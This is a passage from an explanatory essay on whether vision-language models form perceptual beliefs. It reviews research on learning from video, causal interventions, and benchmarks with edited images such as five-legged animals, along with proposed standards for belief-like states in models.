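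The similarity between the models' representations seems to lie mostly in which things are near each other. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected the similarity scores for chance agreement. Most of the similarity in overall layout disappeared, but the agreement on near neighbours remained, and they found the same for models trained on video. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that agreement fell more than sixfold when distances had to match within 0.01 instead of 0.1. A vision model and a language model may therefore both place dogs near wolves, but at different distances. Still, *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) found that the shared structure includes fairly subtle distinctions that people also make.

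A system that has never touched anything can learn from pictures which things are alike, and can learn something similar from text. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this doesn't settle what the system's states refer to, because a matching structure is too easy to find. Such learning also doesn't show that the system managed without help, since people chose what to photograph and write about, and they probably chose many of the same things.

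### A camera on a child's head

Photographs on the internet also give an unrepresentative view of the world. Most are well lit and well framed, and show things that someone thought worth photographing, whereas a child sees the undersides of tables and a lot of floor.

Wai Keen Vong and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2024 that a model could learn some everyday words from recordings made by a camera on one child's head. Like CLIP, the model was trained to match images with words, but its words came from what people said around the child during the recordings. After training, it picked out pictures that matched some of the words it had learned.

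The recordings came from SAYCam, which *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (Su, LeGris and colleagues, 2025) describes as 472 hours of video from three children between the ages of 6 and 32 months, each of whom wore the camera for about two hours a week. That is a small part of a child's waking life, and it contains very little language by the standards of AI. Xie and Alanwar cite an estimate that even a 20-year-old has taken in a thousand to a hundred thousand times less language than a large language model.

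The child's actions shaped what the camera recorded. A child who hears "ball" may turn towards the ball, crawl over to it and hold it up close, until it fills most of the picture. Parents also tend to name what a child is already looking at. The model learned from the results of these epistemic actions without acting or choosing any of the views, rather like the carried kitten in Held and Hein's experiment.

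To test how much the child's choices contributed, researchers could put a second camera in the corner of the same rooms and train another model on its pictures and the same speech. If that model learned far fewer words, the result would show that someone's choices about where to look matter for learning words, but not that the learner has to make them, since the first model learned without choosing where to look.

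### The ball behind the screen

Infants can't explain what they expect objects to do, so psychologists developed a test that requires no words, called violation of expectation. In a typical version, an infant watches a ball roll behind a screen and come out the other side, then watches it roll behind the screen and never reappear. If infants look longer at the impossible event, that suggests they expected the ball to go on existing. Since they might just find one scene more interesting, researchers usually show them similar scenes beforehand until the novelty wears off. Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman used the method in 1985 to test whether five-month-olds know that hidden objects continue to exist.

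Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, gave a similar test to V-JEPA, a model from Meta that learns from video without any text. During training, a program hides parts of a video. An encoder turns what remains into vectors, and a predictor estimates the vectors for the hidden parts. Because the model predicts vectors instead of pixels, it can ignore details such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree.

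In the test, the model receives the beginning of a video and predicts what comes next. The measure of surprise is the size of its error:

surprise = ‖p(f(past frames)) − f(next frames)‖

Garrido and colleagues used pairs of videos, one possible and one impossible, that differed in a single respect, such as whether a ball reappeared. They counted an answer as correct if the impossible video produced more surprise, so guessing would give 50 percent. V-JEPA scored 98 percent on one set, 66 percent on another and 62 percent on a third. It was the only kind of model to do clearly better than untrained networks on all three.

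The amount of training video hardly affected V-JEPA's scores. A version trained on 128 hours of online tutorials still scored over 70 percent on every property in the first set. The kind of video mattered more. A version trained only on short clips of people doing things such as throwing or uncovering objects, about 168 hours in total, scored close to chance. Close views of other people's hands apparently weren't enough for V-JEPA to learn these properties.

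The results also varied with the physical principle being tested. A smaller V-JEPA did well on whether hidden objects continue to exist and whether an object needs support. It did not do significantly better than untrained networks on collisions or on whether one solid object can pass through another. Garrido and colleagues suggest that an agent may have to interact with objects to learn how objects interact. But they also mention that collisions were rare in the training videos and that the model could handle only three or four seconds of video at a time. We can't tell from the experiment which of these explanations is right.

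Garrido and colleagues also tested two vision-language models, Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Because these models produce text, the researchers showed each one both videos and asked which was impossible. The models did only slightly better than untrained networks. Both date from 2024, and developers have since released much stronger ones. But the result shows that a model can train on a great many images and captions and still fail a test that another model passes after training on a few days' worth of video.

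### Harder videos

V-JEPA appears less successful on IntPhys 2, a newer set of videos with moving cameras, changing shadows and more natural obstacles to the view. Su and colleagues used IntPhys 2 to test whether a model learns physics better from a child's view of the world than from internet video. They trained a V-JEPA model on the SAYCam recordings and compared it with three others.

| Model | What it had watched | Score on IntPhys 2 |
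|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 472 hours from children's head cameras | 50% |
| VideoMAE, which predicts pixels | The same recordings | 53% |
| V-JEPA | 128 hours of online tutorials | 54% |
| V-JEPA 2 | More than 1 million hours, mostly online video | 52% |
| People | Ordinary life | 96% |

All four models performed at or barely above chance. Su and colleagues conclude that neither more video nor more childlike video is enough for models of this kind, and suggest adding information about movement. They mention a newer collection whose head camera also records its own acceleration.

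That suggestion is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it, because none of the models had information about movement. Children also hear, touch and taste things, and see far more than 472 hours of video. The people who scored 96 percent had spent years both watching and handling objects, so we can't tell from their score which of the two they learned from. Comparing the child's recordings with the tutorials doesn't help much either, because both models were close to guessing.

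### Sixty-two hours of robot arm

Another way to measure what watching leaves out is to see how much information about action a model needs before it can control a robot. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) first trained a model on more than a million hours of video. They then froze its encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm.

Each frame of the robot recordings came with seven numbers giving the position and orientation of the arm's hand and how far its gripper was open. The change in these numbers from one frame to the next counted as an action. The new predictor, P, learned to estimate what the camera would show after a given action. Its training data did not include what task the arm was doing or whether it had succeeded.

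To use the model, Assran and colleagues gave it a picture of the result they wanted. The program tried out many possible actions in the predictor and chose the sequence a that would bring the predicted scene closest to the goal:

minimise ‖P(a; s, z) − z_goal‖

where s is the present state of the arm and z the encoder's vectors for the present picture. The robot carried out only the beginning of the plan, then the program took in a new picture and planned again. In two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, the arm moved to within 4 centimetres of where it should be. It could also pick up unfamiliar objects and put them somewhere else, with intermediate pictures to guide it.

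This suggests that the model had already learned much of what it needed from a million hours of watching, and that it had relatively little left to learn about which movement produces which change. The result isn't conclusive, because reaching is not a very demanding test. A rival system trained on more than a million robot recordings also reached its targets reliably.

People steered the arms by remote control during the 62 hours, and the model learned from the recordings afterwards, so it had still never moved anything itself when Assran and colleagues connected it to a robot. Unlike ordinary video, the recordings included a label for each movement.

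### A lamp, a bell and a hidden coin

Some things can't be learned by watching, no matter how much video is available. Suppose a box has a lamp and a bell on it. Every minute the lamp either lights up or stays dark, and the bell rings exactly when the lamp is lit. A machine hidden inside the box tosses a fair coin each minute. On heads it switches on both the lamp and the bell, and on tails it does nothing.

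Let X = 1 mean that the lamp is on and Y = 1 that the bell rings. For someone who only watches, the probability of the bell given the lamp is

P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = P(X = 1 and Y = 1) / P(X = 1) = ½ / ½ = 1.

Now someone reaches over and turns the lamp on by hand. The coin no longer controls the lamp, but it still controls the bell, so the bell will ring only if the coin happens to come up heads. To mark the difference, the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do(X = 1) for setting X from outside:

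P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = P(Y = 1) = ½

Compare this with another box, in which the coin controls only the lamp and a wire from the lamp makes the bell ring.

| | Coin controls both | Lamp rings the bell |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp on and bell ringing, with nobody touching the box | Half the time | Half the time |
| Lamp off and bell silent, with nobody touching the box | Half the time | Half the time |
| P(Y = 1 given X = 1) | 1 | 1 |
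| P(Y = 1 given do(X = 1)) | ½ | 1 |

The two boxes look exactly alike until someone touches the lamp, so a model would have no reason to prefer the right answer however long it watched either one. A model that always saw dogs and kennels together would have a similar problem, but a single picture of a dog on a beach would help. No view of an untouched box would help unless it showed the inside.

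Pearl has argued that systems that only fit observed data can learn only associations. If that is true of vision-language models, they could learn that bowls and food go together, but not what would happen if somebody tipped the bowl.

### Somebody else's finger

However, ordinary video is full of people acting on objects, such as by turning on lamps, tipping bowls and dropping cups. As Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) write in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, "Passive data is not necessarily strictly observational." Someone who reads a paper about an experiment, for example, is still learning from an intervention, even though someone else performed it.

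Suppose a model watches 1,000 minutes of the box with the hidden coin. For 900 minutes nobody touches it, and the lamp and the bell come on together in 450 of them. In each of the other 100 minutes a hand turns the lamp on, and the bell rings in about 50. If the model looks only at the minutes with a hand, it gets the right answer, one half. If it ignores the hand and counts every minute with the lamp on, it gets

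(450 + 50) / (450 + 100) ≈ 0.91

and will probably conclude that the lamp rings the bell, with the occasional failure.

The model therefore has to identify the interventions, which is hard if the hand is out of frame. The person's decision to intervene also mustn't depend on the coin. If they reach for the lamp only when they hear the bell, the bell will have rung every time the hand appears, and the recordings will be as misleading as those of the untouched box.

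An agent that presses the switch itself has an advantage on both counts. It has a record of which changes it made, and it can press at random times, so that nothing inside the box affects when it presses. This seems to be the best reason to think that a learner's own action matters. But the advantage is in getting good evidence, and a careful experimenter can pass most of it on to a learner that only watches by labeling the recordings.

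### Learning to experiment from examples

Nobody can film every box, so a model will encounter some that it can't learn about from recordings. Lampinen and colleagues asked whether a system could learn from recordings how to investigate a box that was never filmed.

One experiment used a simulated system of five quantities, A to E, some of which affected others. The connections changed from one episode to the next. An expert program changed each quantity in turn, observed what happened, and then used the results to make one particular quantity as large as possible. The learner, a neural network, learned only by imitating recordings of the expert. D did not affect E, even indirectly, in any of these recordings.

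The learner then took control in new episodes in which D was the main influence on E. It ran the experiments, found the connection and used it, and its results were close to the best possible. Its choices matched the expert strategy better than they matched simpler rules, including rules based only on correlations. In a larger version with ten quantities, the learner received a cue about which five mattered and experimented on only those, even in combinations it had never seen in training.

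Lampinen and colleagues got similar results in a simple visual world. The learner saw objects that differed in colour, shape and texture, and had to change them with a "magic wand" and pick them up to discover which of these features currently earned a reward. It did considerably better if it also had to predict explanations in words during training, such as that an object was right because of its shape. They also gave a text version of the task to Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. After four worked examples, Chinchilla could apply the strategy to a feature that had never been the right one in them, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

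These were small systems with few possible actions, and the recordings came from an expert that experimented perfectly. Lampinen and colleagues note that people, animals and machines can all learn much more efficiently when they act. But they do show that a learner can learn how to experiment without having experimented. To work out the connections in a new system, though, their learners had to intervene in it rather than only observe it.

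A vision-language model that only replies in words can't switch on the lamp itself, but it can ask the user to toss a coin, turn the lamp on whenever the coin lands heads, and report whether the bell rings. Lampinen and colleagues did not test this, since their learners chose and carried out the interventions themselves. The probabilities are the same whoever operates the lamp, though the model has to rely on the user to actually toss the coin.

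## Do vision-language models answer from what they see?

A model that has learned how many legs dogs have can answer "four" when asked about a particular dog in a photograph, without using the photograph, and nearly always be right. But if it would have answered "four" whatever the photograph showed, it has only applied a general belief about dogs, and the photograph hasn't given it a belief about this dog's legs.

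Researchers call this tendency to give the answer that text makes likely, whatever the image shows, a language prior. It arises naturally from training, since "four" is the likely next word after "How many legs does this dog have?", with or without a picture. Ordinary photographs of dogs do little to correct this because nearly all of them show dogs with four legs, just as most pictures of kennels in the earlier example also showed a dog.

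### Removing, swapping and editing the picture

The simplest test for a language prior is to ask a model the same questions with and without the pictures. Suppose a multiple-choice test has 1,000 questions with four options each, and a model gets 800 right with the pictures and 550 right without them. Random guessing would get about 250 right. The wording of the questions therefore accounts for about 300 correct answers beyond guessing, and the pictures add only 250 more.

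If someone asks an open question about a photograph but forgets to attach it, the model should reply that there is no picture. If it describes a blue bowl with a chipped rim instead, no bowl caused the description, so the description can't express a perceptual belief about one. A multiple-choice test can hide whether the model noticed that the picture was missing, because even a person who noticed would guess if they had to pick an option.

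If replacing a picture of a dog with one of a chicken changes the model's answer about the number of legs from "four" to "two", the picture must have some influence. But the model may only have recognised the kind of animal and recalled how many legs it usually has.

The most informative test is to edit the detail that the question is about and leave everything else alone, for example by giving the dog a fifth leg. The influence of that detail is then

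P("five" given the five-legged picture) − P("five" given the four-legged picture).

Here are some invented numbers:

| | P("five"), five-legged picture | P("five"), four-legged picture | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| Model B | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Model B, told to expect something odd | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

Both models do well on ordinary dogs, so a test with only ordinary dogs wouldn't distinguish them. The warning raises Model B's score on five-legged dogs from 5 to 60 percent, but only by making it more likely to answer "five". The picture still has hardly any influence on its answer. Scores on edited pictures therefore mean little without scores on the originals.

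### Five legs and four stripes

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, edited pictures of familiar things, such as by adding a leg to animals, adding a stripe to the Adidas logo and removing pieces from chessboards. Five leading models of early 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, answered every question about the unedited pictures correctly. On the edited ones they averaged 17 percent, and about 76 percent of their answers matched the familiar version. They were right about the legs of edited animals only 2 percent of the time. GPT-5, released later that year, scored 31 percent overall, with 85 percent on chess pieces but only 5 percent on animals.

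*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, on 554 pairs of pictures. Each pair had an ordinary picture and an edited copy, such as a rabbit with four ears. On average, the models counted correctly in 91.6 percent of the ordinary pictures and 49.5 percent of the edited ones. They gave the familiar number for 39.1 percent of the edited pictures and some other wrong number for 11.4 percent. If they were simply bad at counting, we would expect their wrong answers to be spread more evenly.

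If we treat the share of answers as a probability, we can roughly estimate the edit's influence from these figures. The models gave the edited number for 49.5 percent of the edited pictures. They gave it for at most 8.4 percent of the originals, because their error rate there was no higher. The edit's influence was therefore between 0.41 and 0.50. For the people in the same study, who scored 98.9 and 97.5 percent, it was at least 0.96. The pictures clearly influenced the models' counts, but about half as much as they influenced people's.

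Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on ordinary pictures, at 96.9 percent, but only 47.5 percent on the edited ones. The 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 scored 64.6 percent on edited pictures, the highest among the models Alzahrani and colleagues highlight. In the main results, the models answered without a reasoning stage. Letting four of them reason first raised their scores on edited pictures by an average of 3.8 points. None of the 16 was a GPT-6 model, so the newest systems may do better.

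Models also gave the familiar number much more often when the edit had removed a part (64 to 67 percent of the time) than when it had added one (22 to 36 percent). This is partly defensible, because a dog with three visible legs in an ordinary photograph usually has a fourth hidden behind the others, so "four" is a good guess. It was a bad guess here because the relevant part of each picture was in full view.

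### Recognising the animal and recalling the number

The word "dog" in the question could prompt the answer "four". Alzahrani and colleagues tested this by replacing names such as "parrot" with general words such as "animal". The results hardly changed, because the models were recognising the subject from the picture. When the researchers blurred everything except the parts to be counted, accuracy on edited pictures rose by 4.3 points. Vo and colleagues got a bigger effect by removing the backgrounds, which raised the average score from 17 to 38 percent. They also found that putting names into the questions made two models somewhat worse, so words can add to the problem even if they aren't needed to cause it.

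An expectation can also come entirely from the picture. Vo and colleagues drew grids in which the number of dots or tally marks in each cell followed a pattern, then broke the pattern in one cell. When the models miscounted that cell, they gave the number that fit the pattern 56 percent of the time. The researchers invented the grids, so the models couldn't have read about them.

The term "language prior" is therefore slightly misleading, because the picture of the five-legged dog does affect the answer. A picture of a chicken would have led to a different one. A model may have a state that depends on the dog in the picture, while its answer about the legs depends only on what dogs are generally like. This is a good reason to ask whether each belief depends on the picture, rather than whether the model sees.

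One might defend the model by saying that "four" is the rational answer. Suppose one dog in a million has five legs, and a certain view is 1,000 times as likely if the dog has five legs as if it has four, since a second dog could be standing behind the first. The odds that the dog really has five legs are then

(1 / 1,000,000) × 1,000 = 1 / 1,000,

so it almost certainly has four. Belief should respond to all the evidence, including what one already knows about dogs.

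But this defence works best for a brief or partly blocked view, and the edited pictures were clear. Alzahrani and colleagues also told the models that some images were digitally altered and to count only what they saw. That should have removed most of the reason to discount a fifth leg, yet average accuracy on the edited pictures rose only from 49.5 to 53.8 percent. Accuracy on the ordinary pictures barely changed, so this small gain probably came from the pictures.

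Results with stronger hints are harder to interpret. When Vo and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 two labelled examples and told it that the next animal had an unusual number of legs, its accuracy on edited animals rose from 10 to 61 percent. But every edited animal had one extra leg, so the model could have answered by adding one to the usual number. The same hints made o4-mini abandon most of its answers that gave the usual number, but its accuracy rose by only 8 points.

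### Easy questions

Few people ask a model about a five-legged dog, so a model could fail on such pictures and still answer most everyday questions from what it sees. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 questions that people find easy, some with pictures and some in text alone. One question is how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers included only questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once.

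The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and groups of four closely related questions, they averaged 86 percent. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did best on this measure, with 92.4 percent.

Some of that drop would occur even if errors were independent, because a model that is right 97 percent of the time would be right four times in a row only 0.97⁴ ≈ 89 percent of the time. But consistency still matters for belief, because someone who has seen that four mugs have no steam should be able to say so again a moment later.

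Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. That makes sense if the model never detected the steam, since longer reasoning won't add it to the context. But such an error needn't involve a language prior, because a model can try to answer from the picture and still miss a faint detail.

Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) includes a photograph of horses ploughing a field, in which the chains to the plough are taut. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered on all three attempts that the chains were slack. General knowledge would probably have led to the right answer, since we would expect horses pulling a plough to keep the chains tight. Elorian, an AI company, selected the example for display, so we can't infer from it how often such errors occur.

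### From the scene to the word

In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch to study how things in a scene come to affect a model's words. They started with transcripts of adults talking to young children, which include notes about what is happening, such as a child taking a book from her mother. They gave each word two unrelated codes, one for the notes and one for speech. At first, the two codes for "book" were no more closely related than the codes for "book" and "horse", so the model had to learn the connection.

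They then tested 100 nouns. For each one, they compared the probability of the spoken word after a note that mentioned the thing with its probability after a note that mentioned something else:

G = average of log [ P(word given the matching scene) / P(word given another scene) ]

If the probability of "book" is 0.20 when the scene contains a book and 0.02 when it contains a toy, the natural logarithm of the ratio is about 2.3. This is the same comparison as with the five-legged dog, but with a ratio instead of a difference.

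The measure rose during training in Transformers, the design behind most current language models, and in Mamba-2, a newer alternative. It rose very little in LSTMs, an older design that compresses what it has read into a running summary. Wu and colleagues link this to the LSTM's inability to retrieve a particular earlier item by its content. Early in training, how often a word's two codes had appeared near each other explained the gains in Transformers and Mamba-2 well. It explained them less well later, so the models had learned more than which codes tend to occur together.

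Wu and colleagues then examined the attention heads of a 12-layer Transformer, the components that move information between positions in a sequence. They found that some heads in the middle layers, mostly around layers 7 and 8, carried information from the thing in the scene to the position where the model was about to produce the word. They named these aggregate heads. Switching off about seven aggregate heads raised the average surprisal of the correct word from 4.77 to 5.62 (higher surprisal means the model gave the word a lower probability). Switching off the same number of other heads barely changed it, to 4.76.

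Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this part of the study is about how symbols become connected to one another, since the notes are text too. So they also trained models on photographs and conversations about them, using an image encoder that had learned without any text. To make the mismatched scenes, they used an image generator to paint over the object in question. Similar heads appeared, carrying information from the patches that showed the object. Switching these heads off raised surprise from 7.69 to 8.96, while switching off other heads raised it to 8.11.

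This is direct evidence that the word a model produces can depend on the part of the picture that shows what the word names. It doesn't establish what the word refers to, because the patches are still representations inside the model. The experiments also used small models. Wu and colleagues found heads that behaved similarly in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a full-scale model from 2023, but did not systematically test them by switching them off.

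A model may be able to connect what it sees to words without that connection having much effect on its answer. Alzahrani and colleagues found that models paid less attention to the parts they were supposed to count when they gave the familiar number, and that strengthening this attention made them more accurate. But attention isn't always enough. Vo and colleagues describe a model that attended strongly to all five rings of an altered Audi logo and still answered "4".

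### Four standards for a belief-like state

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four requirements for an internal state to count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each to a greater or lesser degree. Herrmann and Levinstein had in mind claims expressed in text, such as that Paris is in France, but their requirements can also apply to a state formed from an image.

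A state is accurate if it is usually right where we would expect the model to know the answer. Herrmann and Levinstein warn that some other property may correlate with truth in the test set. In earlier work, they examined probes that had identified true sentences more than 80 percent of the time. When they added sentences containing "not", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent. Ordinary photographs have the same problem, because what is true of dogs in general is true of nearly every dog they show. Edited pictures can show a dog that differs from dogs in general, so they can test for this problem as the sentences containing "not" did.

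A model in a coherent state answers consistently when the wording changes. If it represents the dog as having five legs, it should answer "no" when asked whether the dog has four. Vo and colleagues asked models yes-or-no questions about the edited pictures, such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", and the models answered correctly only 25 percent of the time. The models had also usually given the familiar number when counting, so their answers were fairly coherent but wrong. Coherence therefore can't distinguish a belief about this dog from an opinion about dogs in general.

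Uniformity requires that the same method of reading the state works across different subjects. There is little evidence about this for pictures, but one training result is discouraging. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) describes two small models that learned to count the legs of simple drawn animals. Their scores on edited photographs of animals rose from 0 to between 22 and 35 percent, but their gains on other edited objects were smaller and less consistent. They seem to have learned something about legs rather than a general habit of checking the picture. However, a model could lack this skill and still represent different subjects uniformly.

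The fourth requirement, use, is that the state helps determine what the model outputs, in the way a belief would. Vo and colleagues tested a small version of LLaVA-OneVision on images of animals with four or five legs. A simple probe distinguished the two with 95 percent accuracy using the image encoder's output, and 89 percent using the last layer of the language model. The model itself was right only 50 percent of the time, no better than guessing, and it answered "four" for 99 percent of the five-legged animals. If the probe was detecting legs, the model had the information but hardly used it, so it didn't believe that the animal had five legs.

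However, the probe may have detected traces of image editing rather than the extra leg. In Vo and colleagues' procedure, an image generator draws a normal animal and then edits in the extra leg. A probe that picked up any traces of that edit would score just as well. Testing the probe on pictures edited without changing the number of legs would show whether this had happened.

### A second picture and a different question

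Suppose a model answers from a photograph that a dog's bowl is full, then receives a second photograph in which the bowl is empty. If the second was taken later, both answers can be right, because the dog may have eaten the food. The photographs conflict only if they show the same bowl at the same time, as when a view from above shows that the apparent food was a pattern on the inside of the bowl. A model with a belief about the bowl should then give up its first answer and ideally explain what caused the error.

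Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how a model's beliefs should change over time. The closest result with pictures comes from Vo and colleagues, who showed models a picture of an ordinary animal beside an edited copy and asked whether the two animals had the same number of legs. The correct answer was always no, but the five models from 2025 gave it only 12 percent of the time. The models hadn't first given an answer about the original picture, so the study didn't test revision. But a model would have to detect that the pictures differ before it had a reason to revise a belief about them.

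Looking more closely at the same picture helped some models. Two versions of Molmo, a model trained to mark the positions of objects in an image, answered correctly for 83 and 90 percent of the edited animals when they marked the legs first. OpenAI's o4-mini could crop and enlarge pictures but did so for only 30 percent of the questions. It got about half of those right, compared with a quarter overall. Those questions may have been easier, since the model chose when to use these tools. Asking the models to double-check their answers raised scores by less than 3 points.

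A belief should also affect answers to questions that aren't directly about it. If a model believes that the dog has five legs, it should recommend five boots for a walk in the snow. If it answers "five" when asked to count but recommends four boots, the count influences its advice less than a belief should. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest altering a model's internal state directly and seeing whether its advice changes to match. In their example, a model that no longer represents umbrellas as keeping people dry might recommend taking a newspaper out in the rain.

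Video games provide some evidence about whether models use what they see for another task. In *See, Symbolize, Act*, Baghel and Chopra (2026) had three older models choose moves in games such as Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 12 points when it had both the picture and a list of the objects' exact positions, but zero with either one alone, so the picture contributed something that the list didn't. When the model first wrote its own list from the picture and then chose a move using both, it scored 12 again.

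Claude could therefore get useful information from the picture, but it used that information to play only after putting it into words. The other two models were better at playing from the picture alone. In Space Invaders, which has many more objects, their own inaccurate lists made them play worse. Baghel and Chopra ran each game only twice per condition, so the exact scores don't mean much.

### A fifth of a second

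People also see what they expect to see. Proofreaders, for example, miss words printed twice. Vo and colleagues tested 78 people on their edited pictures of animals. Each person saw the pictures for a fixed time but could take as long as they liked to answer.

| Viewing time | Correct on edited animals | Gave the familiar number |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 50% | 34% |
| 0.5 seconds | 70% | 18% |
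| 1 second | 83% | 14% |
| 2 seconds | 94% | 5% |

When people saw pictures for 0.2 seconds, they did about as well as the 16 models in *CounterCount* did on that study's edited pictures, and made a similar share of mistakes that matched the familiar object. The pictures were different, so the similarity may be a coincidence. The human results still show that expectation can cause this kind of error in people, who certainly have beliefs. Someone who glimpses a five-legged dog and reports four legs has a false belief about the dog rather than no belief.

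Both human comparisons slightly favored people. Each person in Vo and colleagues' study saw ten pictures, half of them edited, and had probably noticed by the third or fourth that some of the animals were odd. The near-perfect human scores in *CounterCount* are based on the majority answer of 25 people for each picture. If each person were right only 70 percent of the time, and their errors were independent, the majority would still be right about 98 percent of the time. The errors are unlikely to be independent, since a confusing picture confuses many people, but individuals probably scored lower than the published figure.

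Still, a longer look nearly eliminated the human errors. More time to think can't explain the improvement, because everyone had unlimited time to answer. In 0.2 seconds a person hardly has time to move their eyes, while in two seconds they can look at each leg in turn. Similarly, reasoning for longer helped the models only a little, while marking each leg in the picture helped Molmo a great deal. Marking legs is a simple epistemic action that a model can do with a single photograph, without moving through the world.
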